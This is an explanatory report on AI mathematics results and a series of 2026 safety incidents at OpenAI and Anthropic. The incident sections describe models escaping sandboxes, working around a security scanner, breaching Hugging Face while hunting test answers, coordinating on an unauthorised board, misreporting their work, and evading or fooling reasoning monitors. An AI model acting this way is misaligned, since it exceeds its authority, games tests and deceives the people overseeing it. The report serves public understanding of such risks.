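The rumours concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who were working together in a private capacity. They had spent most of a year using Claude and Codex to extend a programme begun by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On 15 August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force, and a week later they verified the result in Lean. It did not solve a Millennium problem. They planned to spend several weeks making the machine-written argument readable.

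On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to say that a rumour was spreading and that he and Alpöge would soon publish. The mathematician asked for details, so that the two sides could avoid competing, and offered computing power. They spoke on 6 September, after OpenAI had its proof. On 8 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their results with an apology for the quality of the writing.

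The two sides agree on much of this sequence but not on what it means.

| Matter | OpenAI's account | Buckmaster's account |
|---|---|---|
| What started the effort | A rumour about two Millennium problems, which OpenAI later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge | Information about their work had reached OpenAI before the first prompt |
| Why the agents tried an outside force | Staff gave different groups all four official versions | Almost nobody else was taking this route, and a model would not choose it within days from the problem statement alone |
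| Human help | Staff directed the agents and shared ideas between groups | OpenAI first described very little human input, then revealed that a whole team had taken part |
| Use of private Codex sessions | Nobody looked at them, but de-identified data may have helped to train the models | He asked about training and received no answer |
| The talks on 6 September | OpenAI offered a joint announcement that recognised the pair's priority | Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he worked at Anthropic |

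Buckmaster also described remarks in these conversations that he took as threats to his career. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", the Hindustan Times reported. The Next Web noted at the time that no independent account of the calls had emerged, so outsiders could not establish what the participants said.

The mathematics provides some evidence about whether OpenAI copied the work. Buckmaster's strongest point is that OpenAI chose to use an outside force, an approach mathematicians had largely neglected. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI concentrated on this approach after learning what he and Alpöge were doing. But the approach is one of the options in the Clay Institute's statement of the problem, so a team that tried every version would have tried it. Unlike the pair's Euler result, OpenAI's has no outside force, and the company says its Navier–Stokes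 proof differs significantly from their work.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem. But the company said it could not rule out that data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. Buckmaster had put all his drafts into Codex, and the breakthrough came about two weeks before the latest training began. Outsiders would need the dated prompts and a record of the training data to settle the matter.

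On the public evidence, the rumour plainly caused OpenAI to start when it did, but copying remains unproven. The rumour wrongly claimed that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a Millennium problem, when they had solved a related one. It still led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars and obtain a stronger result than theirs. Willison compares this to computer security, where word that a flaw exists may be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. A company with enough computing power can solve a problem itself once it hears that the problem may now be within reach.

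The episode also ended OpenAI's own secrecy. Without the rumour, the company might have tested its new model on other problems or announced it much later. Because of the competition, the mathematicians lost their lead and the public learned of an unreleased model while it was still being trained.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the still unreleased model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. One manuscript identifies a region where the zeta function has no zeros, which is partial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. Another proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a different Millennium problem. OpenAI said it had not followed its standard procedure for the Hodge result, so that result may not be typical of the collection.

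Many of the manuscripts come with machine-checked Lean proofs. The others await review, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. In late November, Engadget still expected that confirming the results would take some time (*Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*).

The public already knew from the Navier–Stokes announcement that this model existed and was good at mathematics. The manuscripts added evidence that its ability extended across many fields. Unusual effort on one problem could explain a single proof, but it would be hard to explain hundreds of correct results in different fields that way. The number of correct results matters more than the number of manuscripts, and outsiders will not know how many are correct until they have checked the proofs that are not in Lean.

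### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. Up to one trillion, it gives about 37.6 billion and is wrong by only 38,262. If true, the hypothesis guarantees that such errors stay small however far one counts. Formally, it states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. Many other theorems depend on it.

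Alpöge says that he and Claude worked on the problem from 6 October to 16 November. They started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar result in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. The Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge replaced that technique with transformations applied one after another, and that Claude calculated how many the proof required. The finished argument finds an upper and a lower limit for the same quantity. Comparing the two cancels the largest terms and leaves a limit on the error in counting primes.

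Alpöge chose the general approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. He acknowledged that he had not mastered parts of the argument and that his description of them might make no sense, so he could not have vouched for the whole proof by himself.

#### From discovery to certification

The proof was finished late on Sunday 15 November. Alpöge then sent Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a message that began "Hypothetically, if I were to have ..." and asked for permission to announce the result, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Alpöge's published timeline ends the next day with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of the problem.

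Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, and Alpöge published the next day. He called the timing horrible, rejected what he described as the cynical view of it, and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect", which he did not explain. The obvious explanation is the stock market debut, since companies have to be careful about what they announce just before selling shares to the public. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reported that Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg. People who bought shares on the first day did not know about the proof, while Anthropic's chief executive knew at least that one might exist.

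Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. The project lasted 41 days, so the code averaged more than 400,000 lines a day, which is good evidence that a machine wrote most of it. The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Several news organisations repeated the figure, but Alpöge later said it was a joke. According to Business Standard, he admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage" but pointed out that it compiled.

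The Lean community checked the proof within a day. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, which protected them from any malicious code in the original files. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib.

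This answers the main doubts about a Lean proof, but the certificate covers the original hypothesis, not the generalised one. On 25 November an Anthropic team released a version with 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original length. That should make the argument easier to study, though mathematicians do not yet fully understand it.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December.

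#### Which Claude it was

It is less certain that this proof came from an unreleased model. International Business Times noted that day, in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, that Alpöge's announcement did not identify the version of Claude. Its December article referred to "an internal version of Claude" but gave no source. Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic is known to have confirmed it.

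It is still plausible that the Riemann proof came from an internal model. In August Anthropic announced a partial result on the hypothesis from an unreleased Claude. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised this figure to 67.2 per cent. Alpöge was one of the two mathematicians who validated the result, so he evidently had access to unreleased models. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect the same techniques to prove the whole hypothesis. But an employee with access to an unreleased model may also use a public one, and there is no reliable way to tell from a proof which version wrote it. The Riemann proof is therefore only weak evidence of a gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, although it is strong evidence of what a person and some version of Claude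 could do in November 2026.

### What the proofs show about general ability

A company can run a model on hundreds of problems and publish only the successes. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem. With 300 problems, the company can expect three solutions and has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. The published proofs could all be correct even though the model fails on 99 per cent of its attempts.

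In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented work by an internal version of Astra and claimed that each problem had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a solution. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

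Epoch AI tested the same model, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra, on 68 open problems with a fixed budget and counted the failures. The model solved two, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, ten solutions would take about 340 attempts. OpenAI may have needed far fewer, because its problems may have been easier and it may have chosen them or allocated computing power more skilfully. But anyone who had seen only the ten proofs would probably have guessed a success rate well above 3 per cent.

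OpenAI has taken part in a fairer kind of test, First Proof, for which mathematicians supplied ten research problems. Because outsiders chose the problems, OpenAI could not leave out those that were difficult for its model. It ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to judge without expert review.

Two solutions in 68 attempts is still remarkable, because professional mathematicians had not solved these problems. The Navier–Stokes model was also more capable than Astra, according to OpenAI, and had far more computing power for its task. Epoch's result is consistent with the famous proofs. It gives a better idea of what an ordinary researcher could expect from a fixed budget than the Navier–Stokes proof, which shows what a company could achieve by concentrating its resources on one promising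 problem.

It is harder to say how far this ability extends beyond mathematics. OpenAI argues that a model able to keep a long argument coherent and connect distant fields should also be useful in biology, engineering and AI research. The unit-distance proof gives this some support, since it came from a general-purpose model. But in mathematics a computer can easily reject a wrong proof. If 10,000 agents produce thousands of bad arguments and one good one, Lean can find the good one. A biologist with thousands of machine-written hypotheses would have to test them in a laboratory, and a company with thousands of business plans might not know for years which was best.

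The proofs are good evidence of the models' best performance on problems whose answers can be checked, but much weaker evidence of how reliably the models would do other work.

### The dates for the four disclosures

A result and the model that produced it can have very different ages. The Navier–Stokes proof was three days old when OpenAI published it, while the model's latest training had been running for 11 days and may have started from a much older version. Alpöge's timeline shows that he was using Claude on the Riemann hypothesis by 6 October, 45 days before he published. He may have changed versions during that time, and one of them may already have been publicly available.

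OpenAI has not said when it found the unit-distance proof, but outside mathematicians checked it and wrote a paper before the announcement, so the result was probably at least several days old by then. The release delays are all unknown because neither company has publicly matched these models to products.

| Date or interval | Unit distance | Navier–Stokes | 722 manuscripts | Riemann hypothesis |
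|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result existed | Before 20 May 2026 | 5 September 2026 | Between 28 August and 6 October 2026, if all came from the latest training | 15 to 16 November 2026 |
| Model existed | Before 20 May 2026 | In training from 28 August 2026, probably from an older base | Same model as Navier–Stokes | Version unknown; Claude in use by 6 October 2026 |
| Report date | 20 May 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
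| Confirmation date | 20 May 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 25 November 2026, when an Anthropic team published its shorter version |
| Age of result when published | Unknown | 3 days | Up to 39 days | 4 to 5 days |
| Known age of model when published | Unknown | 11 days of the latest training | 39 days since that training began | At least 45 days if Alpöge used one version throughout |
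| Public access to the model | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

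## Safety incidents and a cancelled release, June to November 2026

In July 2026, two months after announcing that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, OpenAI reported that the same model had also caused trouble inside the company. Over the next four months, the public learned of several other unreleased models because they had broken into someone's systems, reached a safety threshold or failed a test. Developers were the first to disclose some of these cases, while victims or newspapers revealed others.

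### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that OpenAI designed to work on its own for very long periods and let some of its staff use under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way past it. After seeing behaviour that its tests had missed, OpenAI withdrew access, strengthened the safeguards and then let staff use the model again.

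One incident left a public record. OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which are to post entries on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way out of its closed test environment and then submitted its entry publicly.

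The entry contained a real improvement to the training method. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set one of the six while another company was testing it on the same contest. Outsiders were using an unreleased model's discovery before OpenAI explained where it had come from. OpenAI does not say whether they knew its source. Early versions of Mythos had also posted on public websites without permission, but apparently nobody outside Anthropic noticed.

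In another test, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then worked around the scanner and disclosed this in its comments to the user.

OpenAI turned such failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run. OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how often the model misbehaved before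 or after the changes.

The company also gives no date for the pause. It says only that it began restoring access "several weeks" before 20 July, probably in June. OpenAI disclosed the problem once it believed it had a solution, and nobody outside seems to have been pressing for an account. It deserves some credit for volunteering one, but it could also wait until it had good news to report.

### The breach at Hugging Face

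OpenAI's next disclosure was not voluntary. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, the day it published its account of the long-horizon model, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. It acknowledged this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI later explained the discovery at Black Hat, a security conference, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructed the events from that talk. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had noticed the attack, stopped that access and told the public before OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

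The explanation of the agents' goal changed over the following weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring program worked and less in stealing the answers.

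METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI had asked for the analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune.

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The public has an independent account of the week of the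 attack, but the main source for the two months before it is OpenAI itself.

#### Which model it was

Several models took part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames it primarily on "a highly capable, internal-only research model" of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. OpenAI's technical report calls the research model IM1, and the company never intended to release it, according to Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά*, a Greek newspaper article that draws on OpenAI's material, names GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger "pre-release" model, a term that suggests a planned release.

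OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it was then preparing and the obvious candidate, had not taken part. This was one of several additions to its account. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. OpenAI later said that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and a company called Irregular were separate. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as the company dates them and makes them openly. That seems right, and this openness was one advantage of OpenAI's account over the Q* reports, which the company left others to interpret.

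Outsiders learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model that could find security flaws, leave its test environment, work with many other agents and get into Hugging Face's live systems. In one way, this is better evidence than a benchmark score, because the target was real and Hugging Face's staff had not arranged the test.

The incident is poor evidence of how much IM1 could do by itself, because the models were running with reduced safeguards, hundreds of agents took part, and some of them may have been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the protections around its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without those protections, so this behaviour was not limited to the unreleased model.

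### When the developer speaks first

Anthropic disclosed similar breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during faulty cybersecurity tests dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic described only as internal. If the earliest breach happened in April, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later, compared with three to five days for the attack on Hugging Face.

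The difference is probably due largely to who found the problem. A company that notices an intruder has to protect its customers and may want to warn others. A developer may not realise that a test has reached a real system, and once it finds out, it has its own reputation to consider. It is unclear how much of the delay in Anthropic's case came before the company knew.

The same announcement revealed another unreleased Anthropic model, but the public learned little about it except that it had been in a test that went wrong. By contrast, Anthropic had already announced Mythos 5 and given it to selected partners.

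OpenAI was also the first to disclose a set of incidents involving the American government. The Associated Press reported in late September that the company had said its agents probed government websites during the summer. Even if the probing happened on the last day of August, at least three weeks passed before the public heard about it.

Anthropic reported further incidents in October. Its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms and found ways around limits on data and tools, according to Ta Nea. Anthropic said the effects were limited and did not involve customer data or its internal systems. It extended a ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations until it could detect such behaviour reliably. These reports cover only what a developer has found, and the events at Hugging Face suggest that it can miss a lot.

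### A warning before release

A developer can also disclose a dangerous ability before anything goes wrong. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assesses whether a model's abilities, including those in cybersecurity, reach levels called High and Critical, the more serious of the two. OpenAI says in GPT-6 Astra's system card that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even where defences are strong. It can do this without a person directing every stage.

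OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out this level of ability and that it was slowing Astra's release. According to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had told the American government voluntarily. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that promise in February.

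"Could not rule out" is a weak claim about Astra, because it might mean that the model had done alarming things or that OpenAI's tests were too easy to find its limits. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. The company nevertheless required the strictest security for all work involving Astra, and said that a significant number of projects would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. These disruptions to its work made the warning more believable, although news that a model may be dangerously capable is also good publicity for the model.

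OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, followed by paying ChatGPT users over the following days. People outside the company therefore learned of a possible critical cyber ability 27 days before the release, but OpenAI confirmed it only two days before. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber ability to a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

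The launch was less cautious in tone than the warning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, its largest training run. It reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of cyber ability. A perfect score shows that the model is strong but doesn't show how strong, because a model that could only just solve every task would get the same score as a much better one.

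The notices do not show when Astra first had the ability. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the first evidence had emerged over "the past several weeks", which would date the evidence to July or early August, but the ability could be older.

### The release that did not happen

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, became widely known only when OpenAI abandoned it. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where people might have expected to hear about the model.

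OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex to handle more complex tasks with less human help. The Journal reported that the model had behaved more deceptively than the previous version and, in some tests, had not accurately disclosed what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters account, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had improved in some ways and was less inclined to avoid tasks, but was not good enough at staying within its authority or telling users what work it had done.

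Jain's description is gentler than the Journal's, but both probably refer to the same problem. A model that tells a user it has finished a job when it hasn't is communicating badly, and it may also be deceiving the user. The company gave no test scores with its explanation, so readers could not judge how serious the fault was. They also learned very little about the model's capabilities.

Less than four weeks before the decision, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time. The decision also casts doubt on how much that result shows, because Astra's successor failed to meet OpenAI's standard for the same kind of restraint. The successor may have been worse, or OpenAI may have tested it in harder situations, but in either case Astra's perfect result on one test was not a good guide to how the next model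 would behave.

#### Whether it came out later

OpenAI seems never to have released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's agreement in early December to keep supplying a coding service owned by SpaceX covered the 6.2 models, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

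In a document of 18 November, the day after the successor's release, OpenAI described its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria, Exame reports. That description makes sense if OpenAI thinks of the two versions as one product, but the release of the particular model that failed its tests was cancelled.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor, did not clearly solve the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, but the model it then released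 was worse in one such respect than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been an improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's test results to know.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in three months. The first pause, announced on 18 August, stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The company said it paused because of Astra's possible cyber ability and the attack on Hugging Face.

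The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It reached an outside chatbot during a training task. OpenAI dated the incident to 20 September and had announced a pause for its most capable models by 25 September.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, so the pause lasted at most 11 days from the incident. The public had heard about the pause within days but learned of the restart only on 23 October, when Reuters reported that training had resumed with internet access barred. To anyone following the news, the pause therefore appeared to have lasted about four weeks. For three of those weeks, OpenAI was again developing its strongest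 models while outsiders had reason to think it had stopped.

The statement of 18 November added fairly little to this. OpenAI acknowledged that safety work had interrupted internal training and delayed a release, but the public mostly knew that already. Inc. Russia also mentions Control Room, a system that tracks what models are doing on OpenAI's research computers and lets staff stop them. The Insider reports that a model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI said that its monitor had caught the September incident. This was an improvement on July, when the company learned what its agents had done only after the victim went public.

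OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt its competitive position and that it had acted without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks but said this had nothing to do with any security incident. A pause may therefore mean that a model in training has done something frightening, or only that the company wants better security before training starts. The announcements do not include the scores that would help outsiders tell which.

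### How much an incident reveals

An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face is convincing evidence that a model exists and has done a particular thing, because a company can choose a flattering benchmark but is unlikely to cause such an incident deliberately. Hugging Face also had its own records, so OpenAI was not the only source for what happened.

It is much harder to date the ability to carry out an attack like the one in July. OpenAI traces the behaviour behind the breach to May, but models can start to misbehave well before they have that ability.

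Incidents also give a distorted picture of the models as a whole, because investigators examine a model that attacks the wrong computer, but not one that does excellent work in chemistry. The cases of 2026 therefore reveal a lot about hacking and disobedience and almost nothing about other skills. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reasonably cites the Hugging Face attack as a public display of the power of unreleased models. But the attack can't show how far ahead of the public models the unreleased ones were in general.

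OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a better idea of the measurements needed. The company estimated that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its coding agents finished 23 per cent by themselves in March and 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. These are OpenAI's own estimates and describe agents in general instead of one unreleased model, but they are dated and cover different kinds of work, unlike the accounts of the breaches.

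### The dates for the 2026 incidents

The report date for IM1 is 21 July because the public did not know an OpenAI model was involved when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. For the long-horizon model, the table covers the persistent misbehaviour because OpenAI had already announced the model's mathematical ability in May.

| Model | Existence date | Report date | Who spoke first | Undisclosed period | Public access |
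|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | Probably by June 2026 | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI | At least several weeks | Not established |
| IM1 | By 11 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face on the attack; OpenAI on the model | At least 10 days | None; OpenAI never intended to release it |
| Anthropic's unnamed internal model | Between April and July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | Up to about 4 months from the first known breach | Not established |
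| GPT-6 Astra (cyber ability) | By 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown; possibly several weeks | From September 2026, with the full cyber ability restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | The Wall Street Journal | Unknown | None; successor released 17 November 2026 |

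## Keeping the strongest models internal, and the duty to disclose them

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported a debate at OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to stop releasing their strongest models altogether, a much broader step than OpenAI's shelving of a single model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer has no customers to inform about a model it never launches, so the public would have to rely on leaks, accidents and legally required disclosures.

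### What the staff said and what is on record

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills, the article's author, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their latest models. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers had found them difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

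The sources blamed the loss of control on two things. The first is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a good score. A more capable model finds more ways to earn that score without doing the task properly, including by bypassing safety restrictions. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced models write down less of their reasoning and sometimes invent an innocent version for the people checking it. A monitor that reads the invented version could approve an action it should have stopped.

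Mills's article draws on two dozen sources, far more than the handful behind the first Q* reports. But Mills does not say how many of them work at each company or how many hold each view, and "many employees" might be a small share of the staff. The article gives no test scores and no dates for the behaviour it describes.

Named people and documents support parts of the account. Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that he expected the main methods of checking models' alignment to degrade further. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model already on sale, reported that it was better in some tests at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Pistillo notes that METR's review of four companies' internal models in early 2026 found them about two months ahead of the public ones on average. The review confirms that a gap existed in the spring, but not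 that the gap in November was as large as Axios's sources claimed.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were among them. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so the signatories do not necessarily agree with the most worried of Axios's sources.

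Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees had accused executives of losing touch with the risks and feared that they would put profits first. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the article includes no reply from executives to the charge about profits.

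In the replies Axios published, neither company denied having much stronger models, and neither had announced an end to releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the article. Exame reports that the company began offering a version of a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in ChatGPT the day before the article. The existence of stronger internal models is therefore well supported. The reported debate about withholding them is plausible, but the reports rely on unnamed sources, and the debate had not led to a public decision.

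### What Pachocki's figures reveal

Pachocki's essay of 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, contains something that the staff accounts lack, which is measurements. They give the log perplexity of OpenAI's pretrained models, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table below converts it to perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

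perplexity = e^(log perplexity)

OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft, which has access to the same test, then published a score for its own model, MAI-2 Base. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said the score was close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

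| Model | Log perplexity | Perplexity | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | Not given |
| OpenAI model tested on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Original mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

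Outsiders can use these figures to rank OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. The graph is the best public evidence that OpenAI had a stronger model in November than any it was selling, and it comes from the company's chief scientist under his own name.

Outsiders cannot learn from the figures what the stronger model can do. The figures leave out what post-training adds, and they depend on the choice of text. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given what OpenAI had trained them on, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general ability. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

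It is also hard to tell how much a given improvement in the score matters. A programmer could reasonably have written several things next, so no model can always predict the next token, and the score has an unknown floor above zero. If the floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 per cent of the avoidable error, compared with only 13 per cent if the floor is 0.3. Pachocki expects that, near the floor, smaller changes in the score will mean larger jumps in intelligence.

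Comparing companies is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently. A model that works in longer tokens has fewer but harder predictions to make. Suleyman suggests a measure that corrects for this:

bits per byte = log perplexity ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

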